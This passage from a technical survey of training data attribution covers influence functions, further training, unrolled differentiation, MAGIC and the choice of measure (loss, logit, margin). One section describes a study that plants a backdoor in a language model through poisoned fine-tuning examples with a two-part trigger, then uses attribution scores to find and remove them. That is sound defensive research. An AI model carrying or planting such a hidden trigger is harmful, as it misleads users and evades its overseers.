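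The influence formula has been proved not to require a convex loss. If the trained weights are at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, a slightly changed loss has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives its approximate position. Inverting the Hessian can still be unsafe. In one ResNet, an image classifier, the Hessian had an eigenvalue of about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001, far too small to cancel it. One solution is to use only the directions with the largest curvature and keep the weights fixed in the others.

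Two more assumptions concern the path that training takes. The Hessian-based formula does not account for this path, so retraining is not guaranteed to reach the nearby point. TracIn adds up the contributions of separate steps along the path, but it omits the effect that a change at one step has on every later step. Schioppa and colleagues derived the term for this effect.

The assumption Schioppa and colleagues could not repair is that a model's final parameters change in proportion to a small change in an example's weight. If the parameters of two training runs differ by a small amount δ before a gradient step, they differ by roughly (1 − ηH)δ afterwards, where η is the learning rate and H the curvature. In a direction with curvature −5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the difference grows by 5% per step. After 100 steps, it would be about 130 times larger if the curvature stayed the same.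 Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the difference that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They also observed exponential growth when training their ResNet and fine-tuning BERT, a language model.

They then tested how long influence scores remain useful. Starting from a saved model, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example, continued training, and recorded the change in loss on 16 test examples. They repeated this for 32 training examples, keeping the batch order fixed so that the runs differed only in the example's weight. For BERT, the scores correlated well with the measured changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, the correlation was lower from the start and declined steadily.

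Schioppa and colleagues conclude that an influence function can at most predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning, and that evaluating it against retraining from scratch is a mistake. This view is close to the PBRF, whose penalty on moving away from the trained weights resembles stopping early. But they object that the PBRF analysis relies on convexity. The objection matters less at the trained weights, where the curvature of the PBRF's objective is the Gauss–Newton matrix plus λ and therefore always positive. Further away the objective may not be convex, and the PBRF doesn't show how many training steps the prediction stays accurate for.

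### When only the final model is available

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model may be unable to retrain it because they have the finished weights and the training data but not the original training code or any intermediate checkpoints. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that this researcher can measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, but not how much the example contributed to the model, because that would require going back to before training.

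Wei and colleagues define this sensitivity by *further training*. Starting from the final weights, train once on the full dataset and once without the example, then compare the two resulting models:

aᵢ = E[ g(θ after further training without example i) − g(θ after further training on everything) ]

where g is the measured behaviour on the query and E averages over random choices such as the order of the data. Subtracting the full-data run removes the effect of simply training for longer. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with training stopped at 3, the two runs end at 2 and 4 if they continue to convergence, so deleting the 10 lowers θ by 2.

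Bae and colleagues had tried a similar subtraction without averaging over random choices. On four small datasets, the results had a correlation with influence estimates of between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm-start retraining. Wei and colleagues prefer further training to the PBRF as a reference because it uses the normal training objective, whereas the PBRF's objective was designed to be closer to influence functions.

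Wei and colleagues show that familiar attribution methods approximate further training when the weights move only a little. With a linear approximation of the loss around the final weights and a penalty on distance from them, the difference between the two runs is proportional to the example's gradient, and the score is gradient similarity. Including the curvature gives a damped influence function with an additional term that corrects for unfinished training. In the example, the ordinary undamped formula at θ = 3 predicts a fall of 1.75. The additional term changes this to 1.5, the value the influence function would give at the true mean. The usual methods omit this term, and Wei and colleagues also left it out of their main experiments.

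Those experiments compared eight methods with further training, averaged over 100 random seeds, on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one text dataset. Gradient similarity often matched further training well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions computed with LiSSA or conjugate gradient were steadier, and sometimes improved, but never matched further training as well as gradient similarity did at its best. Averaging over more seeds improved the match, mostly within the first 10 or 20. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that on some datasets the scores may not resemble further training at all. For large models, we therefore still lack a reliable way to answer even the local question with little compute.

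Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate a local effect without inverting a Hessian. They draw many sets of weights from a probability distribution that favours a low training loss and a short distance from the trained weights. The influence of example i is

−Cov(loss on example i, loss on the query),

where the covariance is over these sampled models. For example, if nearby models that do worse on an encyclopedia entry about Poland also tend to do worse at predicting "Warsaw", the covariance is positive, and giving the entry more weight would lower the loss on the query. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of this quantity is the damped influence function. The sampling can also reflect more complicated curvature, but how tightly to concentrate the samples around the trained weights is part of the definition,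 so different settings ask about slightly different neighbourhoods.

In tests on small image classifiers, they retrained on random subsets of the data and checked how well each method predicted the results. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian, although it took about five times as long. On the largest language models they tried, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, but retraining was too computationally demanding for them to check those scores.

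### Is a local answer good enough?

Many users do want to know how a retrained model would differ. A developer deciding whether to drop a data source from the next model will train that model from scratch, so the effect of a small adjustment to the current model isn't directly relevant.

The local answer can also miss data that mattered early in training. The coffee receipt determined how the café model divided £6 between the two items, but every local method gives the receipt a score of zero because the finished model fits it perfectly. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that influence functions use only the final weights, so they can't distinguish an example used early in training from one used late. This makes them unsuitable for training in several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Methods that differentiate through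 a recorded training run can account for timing, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks their scores by resuming from a saved optimiser state with the data in the same order.

Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions don't need the exact effect of retraining. For example, finding mislabelled examples only requires ranking them near the top of a list. They gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a reduced version of MNIST, then ranked all the images by how much removing each one would affect the training loss according to the PBRF. The top 20% of the list contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did similarly well.

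That experiment tests whether the scores find wrong labels, but not whether removing the examples improves a newly trained model. Li and colleagues tested both on 45,000 photographs, a fifth of them wrongly labelled. They ranked the photographs using LiSSA on a ResNet-18, removed the top tenth and retrained. With the best choice of which behaviour to measure, 78% of the removed photographs had wrong labels, and removing them raised test accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while removing a random tenth lowered it. So scores based on the finished model can identify examples whose removal helps a retrained one. But those scores may still have missed something useful, because TracIn, which follows the training path, raised accuracy by 3.2 points at its best.

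The evidence is weaker for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For properties such as a grammatical pattern or a fact about the world, they also trained a second model without the examples that contained the property, to check that the ability came from those examples. They then tested whether influence scores on the model trained on all the data could find these examples. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or removing data in large language models. A high score is therefore a reason to try removing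 an example and retraining, but it can't replace that experiment.

Local scores are better suited to making small corrections to an existing model. When a model got a test example wrong, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. With BERT on sentiment classification, this corrected the prediction far more often than doing the same with random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. With ResNet on photographs, it raised the success rate by only 2%. They suspect this is because the influence scores were less accurate for that model to begin with.

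## Is the question about one particular model or about the training procedure on average?

Training twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two different models. Someone who asks about the effect of a training example may therefore want to know how one existing model would have turned out without it, or how models trained without it would turn out on average.

The café model shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose the price of a cake starts at £3, and the price of a coffee starts at £0 or £2 depending on the seed. With both receipts, every run ends at £2 for a coffee and £4 for a cake. If the developers delete the coffee receipt, gradient descent raises both prices equally until they add up to £6, so a coffee ends at £1.50 under one seed and £2.50 under the other. Deleting the receipt lowers the coffee price by 50p in one model and raises it by 50p in the other.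 The average coffee price stays at £2, but the price in each run now depends on the seed.

### Reducible and irreducible error

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of an attribution method into two parts. Let w be a list of weights for the training examples (1 for included, 0 for deleted), f(w) the measured behaviour of a model trained with those weights, and f̂(w) the method's prediction. Averaging over seeds gives

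E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The first term on the right is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the average outcome exactly. The second is the irreducible error, the variance between seeds, which no improvement in the method can change. In the café without the coffee receipt, a prediction of £3 has an average squared error of 1.25, of which 1 is reducible. A prediction of £2 has an average squared error of only 0.25, which comes from not knowing the seed.

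The scores themselves can also be noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) lists among the causes randomness in the model used to compute them and random compression of gradients. It notes that researchers commonly average the scores from several independent runs of a method.

Ilyas and Engstrom use the term *single-model attribution* for the question about one particular model. They fix every random choice, including the model's initial weights and the order of the data, so that the same weights on the training examples always produce the same model and the irreducible error is zero.

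Using the same seed isn't enough to reproduce this counterfactual. In their setup, a deleted example keeps its place in its batch with a weight of zero, and every other example appears at the same step as before. If developers instead remove the example from the file and retrain with the same seed, the shuffling routine will usually order the remaining examples differently. The resulting model may then differ from the original for the same reason that models trained with different seeds differ.

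### Following a weight change through training

*Unrolled differentiation* calculates how a small change in one example's weight would have altered a recorded training run. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t steps change as the weight of example k falls. It starts at zero, because the initial parameters don't depend on the data. Each step then updates it by

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + (η/B)∇ℓₖ(θₜ),

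where η is the learning rate, B the batch size, Hₜ the curvature of the loss on the current batch and ℓₖ the loss on example k. I is the identity matrix. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second applies only when the batch contains example k.

Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, is trained on the numbers 10, 1, 2 and 3, one at a time in that order. θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway to the current number, giving 5, 3, 2.5 and 2.75. We can estimate the effect of deleting the 10 from its gradient at θ = 0, which is −10, so r₁ = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5. The 1 is not being deleted, so only the first term applies at the next step and r₂ = 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5. Two more halvings give −0.625, so deleting the 10 should lower the final θ from 2.75 to 2.125. Running only the other three steps does give 2.125.

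The prediction is exact because the 10 appears only once. If training makes a second pass through the numbers in the same order, the predicted fall is 0.49 and the true fall is 0.53.

If the 10 comes last instead of first, deleting it lowers θ by 3.94, from 6.06 to 2.13. Over all 24 orders, the average fall is 2. The undamped influence formula uses only the final weights, and it ranks the two runs in the wrong order, predicting a larger fall when the 10 comes first (1.81) than when it comes last (0.98).

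Following one training example forward gives its effect on every query. Working backwards from one query gives the effect of every training example, which is usually more useful. Suppose the query simply asks for the final θ in the original run:

| Step | Number | Movement of θ | Share of the movement that lasts to the end | Effect of the number on the final θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.25 |
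| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | +5 | 0.125 | +0.625 |

The backward pass needs the model's state at every training step, and storing all those states takes too much memory for a large network. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

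That paper proposed an approximation called SOURCE, which needed only six saved checkpoints in most of its tests. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, it multiplies the example's gradient in a direction with curvature σ by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ.

This is close to 1/σ in steep directions, as in an influence function, and close to ηK in flat directions, as if the gradients at each step added up. With a single segment, SOURCE is roughly an influence function with a damping constant of 1/(ηK).

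SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods in most tests, including tests on models trained only briefly or on two datasets in turn. But even when it uses checkpoints from one run, it estimates an example's average effect over different orders of the data. A year later, Ilyas and Engstrom did the exact calculation on much larger models.

### MAGIC

MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to the weight of each training example, through an entire fixed training run. To predict how deleting a set of examples would change the loss, it adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign.

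It relies on the REPLAY algorithm, which *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced to avoid storing every training state. Because the run is deterministic, REPLAY can save a few states and recompute the others by repeating parts of training. It divides the run into segments and saves the state at the start of each, then divides the last segment in the same way, and continues until the remaining states fit in memory. Storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

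An exact derivative is useful only if training is *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in the data weights roughly doubles its effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often isn't smooth and can give infinite derivatives. To measure smoothness, they changed some training images by a small amount and then by twice that amount, and checked whether the model's parameters kept moving in the same direction. For an image classifier, they made training smoother by using wider networks, making the final outputs smaller, and normalising values before each activation function instead of after it. These changes slightly reduced accuracy.

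Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler remedy of training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data in those early steps. Numerical problems can still remain. *MathaMAGICal* reports that, over a full run, the quantity MAGIC carries backwards through training can become too large for the computer to represent. Schioppa and colleagues found that small differences between runs can grow exponentially, which may explain this.

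MAGIC is hard to apply to an existing model unless its developers kept enough information to repeat the run exactly and used a smooth training procedure.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random subsets of the training data, retraining with everything else fixed, and measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). When they deleted 1% of the data for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss correctly, whereas earlier methods got the order of magnitude wrong.

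Some of the gap may come from the choice of question, since the earlier methods weren't designed to follow a single run. The Gemma-2B result covers only fine-tuning data, not the much larger pretraining set. MAGIC became less accurate as the deleted share rose towards 20%, because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. Random deletions are an easier test than removing many similar examples together, which Gunn (below) considers one of the most important uses.

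### Many queries at once

Attributing 500 answers with MAGIC requires 500 backward passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces this number by starting each pass from a weighted mixture of queries. Because differentiation is linear, the pass returns the same mixture of the queries' scores, so a few well-chosen mixtures can provide estimates for all the queries. The paper's SPELL method chooses each mixture using the results of earlier ones and pairs each backward pass with a forward pass.

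The table shows the LDS for 500 queries after deleting a random 1% of the data:

| Backward passes | Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | Language model fine-tuned on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact MAGIC) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

SPELL beat the alternatives that used the same number of passes, such as random mixtures (0.25 on CIFAR-10 with 50 passes), but with 50 passes it was less than half as accurate as MAGIC. A related method, MAGE, recovered the scores better but predicted retraining less well. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error in the scores was only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. MAGE prioritizes queries with large scores, while LDS counts every query equally.

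The method in Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) does not require the queries in advance. During training, it repeatedly changes all the data weights in random directions and records how the final parameters respond, including the curvature that MAGIC leaves out. These records can later be used to predict how deleting any small set of examples would change the answer to any query for the same run. Because the records include curvature, more computation can make the prediction as accurate as desired.

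Gunn's proof assumes stability, meaning that the higher-order effects of changing the weights shrink quickly. The extra computation and storage grow roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error roughly quadruples them. Gunn has checked the stability assumption only in minimal experiments on microgpt, a very small language model, so we don't yet know whether it holds for large ones.

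### The whole range of outcomes

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as one draw from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it. This difference can be measured as the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the café, deleting the coffee receipt leaves the mean price of a coffee unchanged but raises the variance from 0 to 0.25, and the Wasserstein distance is 50p.

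They found the same pattern in a small regression problem. Deleting one data point moved the average prediction the most, while deleting a neighbouring point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the effect. *f-INE* (2025) similarly defines influence by how easily a statistical test can tell two distributions apart, but it compares distributions of gradient products instead of retrained models.

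Rege separates this randomness from the effect that a model can have on its own later data.

The distributional view also gives a new justification for influence functions, besides the PBRF. Suppose training uses all N examples at every step and has nearly converged, so that the gradient and curvature hardly change. The recursion becomes

r = (I − ηH)r + (η/N)∇ℓₖ,

and solving it gives r = (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓₖ, the influence function's estimate for deletion. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, this is −1.5 for the 10, as before. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for training on random batches, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. Among other conditions, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace and the weights must settle at a local minimum.

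The limit can also include a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. This component depends on the history of the run, and influence functions miss it. On a concrete-strength dataset, it was tiny, and the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training. The component can matter more when deletion itself makes a direction flat. In the café example, the receipt's influence score is zero in every run, so influence functions predict no increase in the spread of prices.

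### When poor agreement is only noise

Earlier researchers took the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining as evidence that influence functions fail. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the mismatch may only reflect noise, because deleting one example from a large dataset has a much smaller effect than changing the random seed.

Suppose deleting the encyclopedia entry lowers the average probability of "Warsaw" by 0.002, while the probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. We would learn almost nothing about the effect by comparing one run with the entry to one without it. We would need about 450 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference to a third of the effect. By comparing distributions over many runs, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common attribution methods could give good approximations of the effect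 of leaving out one example.

Researchers can reduce the noise by using the same initial weights and batches for both models in each comparison. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 seeds and 50 deleted examples, which took 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model. Testing more queries on the same runs helps less because the queries share the random errors of those runs, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* points out.

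Noise doesn't explain every failure, because averaging over more seeds wouldn't remove the warm-start gap that Bae and colleagues measured.

### When each answer is useful

Single-model attribution suits questions about something a particular model did. Gunn gives the example of a model that generates content resembling the work of an artist in its training data. To find out whether the artist's work caused the resemblance, we would ask how likely this model would have been to produce the same content without that work. An average over newly trained models could be misleading, since the effect might be strong in this training run and weak in most others.

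A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average effect, because nobody knows in advance how the next run's random choices will turn out. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds also gives the average effect, but an accurate average can't be used to recover the prediction for one model.

The full distribution matters to developers who want consistent training results or worry about rare failures. If a dangerous behaviour appears in one run in 50, an example that doubles its frequency changes the average by only two percentage points, which is easy to overlook. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest using distributional scores to find examples whose removal would make training more repeatable.

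## Which aspect of the model's behaviour is being explained?

An attribution score describes a change in one number, so someone has to choose a number to represent the behaviour. Ilyas and Engstrom keep this choice, the measurement function, separate from the training procedure, so a user can measure something else without changing the data or the training run. Most examples so far use the loss on the query, which is convenient because training already computes it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that any measurement function is possible in principle, although some work better in practice. Its experiments use the absolute error for regression, a margin for most classifiers and the training loss for GPT-2.

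A model that chooses among answers first gives each one a raw score, its *logit*. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The main ways to measure the model's behaviour are:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Loss | Negative log probability of the given answer |
| Logit | Raw score of the answer |
| Margin | Answer's logit minus the logit of its strongest rival |
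| Contrast | Difference in score between the answer and one named alternative |
| Change in meaning | Whether the changed model's own answer still makes the same claim |
| Behavioural rate | How often the model does something, such as refuse, over a set of prompts |

Suppose a model completing "The capital of Poland is" chooses among Warsaw, Kraków and Berlin, with logits of 3, 1 and 0. The probability of "Warsaw" is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Deleting one of three training pages would change the first four measures as follows:

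| Effect of deleting the page | Loss | Logit of Warsaw | Margin | Contrast with Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three logits fall by 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Berlin's logit rises by 1 | +0.07 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Kraków's logit rises by 0.5 | +0.07 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Measured by the logit, the first page gets all the credit, although deleting it would leave every probability unchanged. Measured by the margin, the third page gets all the credit, because deleting the second page only brings Berlin level with Kraków, which leaves the margin unchanged.

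### Loss and margin

When there are only two possible answers, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Raising the margin by 0.5 lowers the loss by about 0.22, to 0.474. If the probability is 0.99, the margin is 4.60, and the same increase lowers the loss by about 0.004, from 0.010 to 0.006.

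The slope of the loss against the margin is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer, so a training page that strengthens an answer the model is already sure of barely changes the loss. The loss suits a user who cares how often the model will be wrong, since the chance of an error only falls from 1% to 0.6%. A user who wants to know which pages make the answer hard to overturn would do better with the margin.

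For a single query, choosing between loss and margin doesn't affect the ranking of training examples. Li and colleagues prove that two measures give the same exact ranking if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Each example's effect is measured from the same original model, so ranking the examples by effect is the same as ranking the changed models by the measure, and a strictly increasing function preserves that order. Loss falls as the margin rises, so the two rankings match once the sign of one measure is flipped.

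With more than two answers, the same result holds for the *soft margin*, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the clothing-picture experiment, the soft margin gave the same ranking as the loss. The result doesn't hold for the raw logit or the margin over the strongest rival answer, as the Warsaw table shows.

The proof also assumes that each deletion leads to a single model. Suppose training without page A gives margins of 0 and 4 under two random seeds, while training without page B gives 1.9 under both. The average margin is lower without page B (1.9 against 2), but the average loss is higher without page A (0.36 against 0.14). Which page matters more therefore depends on whether we measure margin or loss.

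### Averaging over queries and tokens

Averaging over several queries can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose one query has an answer with a probability of 0.5 and another has one with a probability of 0.99. Page A raises the margin on the first query by 0.3, and page B raises the margin on the second by 1. Page B has the larger effect on the average margin, 0.5 against 0.15. But page A lowers the average loss by 0.069 and page B by only 0.003. A user who averages the loss is mostly finding out about the queries on which the model is unsure. (Averaging over a whole test set turns the question into one about an example's general worth, which the next section takes up.)

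The loss on a long response is usually also an average over its tokens. If a response has 49 tokens of explanation followed by one token for the answer, a rise of 1 in the loss on the answer moves the average by only 0.02. Small changes in the loss on the explanation can hide it.

A contrast can remove some of this irrelevant text. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and then by that influence minus their influence on "The boy hurt herself". The two sentences share most of their words, so the difference in influence should mainly concern the pronoun. For facts and for two of the four grammatical patterns they studied, the two rankings were fairly similar. For pronouns like "himself", and for words like "anymore" that usually need a negation, the contrast was essential. But someone has to supply an alternative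 and know that it is wrong, which is often impossible outside such tests.

### Finding mislabelled photographs

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters, using CIFAR-10 training photographs of which a fifth had wrong labels. Each method ranked these photographs by how much they harmed the model's behaviour on 5,000 others with verified labels. The table shows the average precision of each ranking, which is 1 if all the wrong labels come first and about 0.2 if the order is random.

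| Method | Loss | Logit of the correct class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

TracIn is slightly ahead of LiSSA when each method uses its best measure, but LiSSA is far ahead when both use the loss. The logit was also the best measure for TracIn on three other network designs and at every proportion of wrong labels from 5% to 40%, whereas LiSSA always did better with the loss or the margin.

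The factor (1 − p) may explain why TracIn did better with the logit than with the loss. With the loss, a verified photograph counts for very little at any TracIn checkpoint where the model already classifies it confidently, while the logit has no such factor. This doesn't explain why LiSSA got worse with the logit, since LiSSA uses only the final model.

The best measure also depends on how many photographs someone plans to inspect. Gradient similarity gave a better overall ranking with the loss, but 99.5% of the photographs in its top 1% had wrong labels with the logit, compared with 84% with the loss. For TracIn, the logit was the better measure and also led to a better model. Removing the top tenth of TracIn's ranking raised test accuracy by 3.2 points with the logit and by only 1.1 points with the loss.

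### Finding poisoned examples in a language model

Li and colleagues ran two similar tests on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 school science questions. Each training response gave an explanation followed by the letter of an answer. In the first test, 500 responses had a wrong answer. One of these explained that a car key is about 2 inches long and then chose the option "2 feet". Another 500 responses had an explanation taken from a different question.

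The best measure depended on which part of the response was wrong, and no single measure would have found both kinds of error well. For the wrong answers, the answer's logit and margin had an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation had 0.11 to 0.13, about as good as guessing. For the mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer's margin.

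The second test used a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain signal appears. In 500 poisoned examples, a question marked as part of a "Review Set" contained a trigger phrase about a "calibration protocol" and had a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the phrase in a "Practice Set" question with the right answer, so the phrase alone did not signal a wrong answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both signals, but was still about 94% accurate on questions that had only one.

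To find the poisoned examples, Li and colleagues measured the model's behaviour on questions that set off the backdoor. TracIn had these results:

| Measure | Average precision | Poisoned examples among the top 500 | Attack rate after removing the top 500 and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11% | 79.5% |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 50% | 56.3% |
| Margin of the answer | 0.782 | 75% | 5.1% |
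| Logit of the answer | 0.872 | 84% | 5.3% |

Removing the top tenth of TracIn's ranking by the logit worked about as well as removing all 500 poisoned examples, which gave an attack rate of 5.0%. Removing the top tenth also barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. The average precision for the whole response varied greatly between the three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.223.

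Some methods performed poorly even with a good measure. Gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS (the last two compare compressed gradients) reached at most 0.221 with any measure, and removing the examples they ranked highest using the answer's logit left the attack rate close to 80%. The query also mattered. When Li and colleagues left the trigger out of the query, or measured the correct answer instead of the harmful one, TracIn's average precision was at most 0.309.

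When the backdoor test was repeated on two other models, TracIn again scored higher with the answer's logit than with the response loss. On Gemma-2-9B-it, it scored 0.855 with the logit and 0.246 with the loss. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned the backdoor less well, the scores were 0.464 and 0.115, and plain representation similarity did better than either, at 0.626. The logit could be used only because the misbehaviour consisted of choosing a particular letter.

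### Would the answer mean something else?

The loss, the logit and the margin are all measured on a fixed piece of text, but a user may care more about what the changed model would write instead. Worledge and colleagues therefore define two measures of a source's contribution. Under the usual measure, a source contributes if training without it changes the loss on the original output. Under the other, a model trained without the source answers the question again, and the source scores 1 if the new answer no longer supports the original one and 0 if it still does.

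In one example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If a model trained without a particular source answers "3,475,000 meters", that source scores 0, because the claim is the same. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source scores 1, because the original figure doesn't follow from the vaguer answer. The score depends on how closely the answers must match. If they must match word for word, the answer in metres also counts as a change.

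The loss can rise a lot without changing this measure, or rise only slightly when the measure does change. A model that switched to metres could have a much higher loss on the original wording without having lost the fact. Now suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.41 and "Kraków" 0.40. If deleting a page changes these to 0.39 and 0.42, the loss on "Warsaw" rises by only 0.05, but the answer becomes wrong. If the probability of "Warsaw" instead falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises by 0.50, but the answer stays the same.

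Worledge and colleagues note that earlier work on training data measured the loss, and they recommend more research on changes in output. But if a source is scored by whether removing it changes the output, almost every source would score 0, including each of the many pages that name Warsaw. The score therefore can't distinguish a page whose removal brings the model close to a different answer from one whose removal has no effect.

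### Stand-ins for behaviour without a gradient

A change in meaning, a correct answer and a refusal are all yes-or-no outcomes. A tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't affect such an outcome, so its gradient is usually zero, and it is undefined where the outcome flips. Influence functions and TracIn rely on gradients, so researchers measure something smoother in place of the behaviour.

When a model samples its replies at random, its chance of refusing a prompt, for example, is the total probability of all the replies that refuse. This chance changes smoothly with the model's parameters, but estimating its gradient requires generating many replies and judging each one, so researchers often use a proxy that takes less computation.

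Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, wanted to know which training sentences teach a language model 15 patterns of English grammar. They aimed to explain the model's accuracy, meaning how often it gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. As a stand-in for accuracy, they used ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the grammatical sentence's log probability minus the ungrammatical sentence's. This is the two-answer loss again, so a pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient and a pair with a margin of 4.6 has a weight of 0.01.

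They tested the stand-in by checking whether accuracy itself changed. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't directly contain it, about 2.5% of the training set, and retrained. They then measured accuracy on pairs not used in the ranking. For every pattern and in all five models they trained, accuracy fell more than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra fall was about 12 percentage points. Accuracy generally fell most on patterns the models had not learned well, as expected, since the stand-in gives most weight to uncertain pairs.

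If accuracy had not fallen, this test couldn't have shown whether the stand-in or the influence estimate was at fault. Li and colleagues partly separated the two by keeping the attribution method fixed and changing only the measure.

Refusal is harder to represent because a model can refuse in many ways. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log probability that a reply begins with "I can't". To check this measure, they generated full replies to 11,000 prompts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The measure accounted for about 88% of the refusals. On a balanced sample, its AUROC was 0.764, which means that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher value than a randomly chosen answered prompt about 76% of the time.

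That check is useful, but it compares different prompts within one model. Attribution concerns how the outcome for the same prompt differs between models trained on different data, and a stand-in could track the outcome well across prompts but badly across models. Habibi and colleagues also added "I can't provide this." to the start of the refusals in their fine-tuning data so that they would match the stand-in. An example that taught the model to refuse in other words might receive too little credit.

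Researchers can also turn an open-ended tendency into multiple-choice questions. *f-INE* describes a model fine-tuned on data that included 50 subtly negative responses about each of several subjects, including Joe Biden. The test for each subject had ten two-choice questions, and a higher score meant a more negative attitude. Researchers can compute an ordinary loss on such questions, but ten questions can't show how often the model would be negative when writing freely.

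### Measuring a concept inside the model

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure the model's internal activity instead of its output. Researchers can often find a direction v in a layer's activations that corresponds to a trait, for example by comparing the activations for malicious and ordinary replies. If a(x) is the layer's activation on a query x, the measure is the dot product v·a(x), and a training example z has the score

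∇(v·a(x))·H⁻¹∇L(z).

This is an influence function with the gradient of the concept in place of the gradient of the query's loss. (Its sign is the reverse of Koh and Liang's derivative for added weight.)

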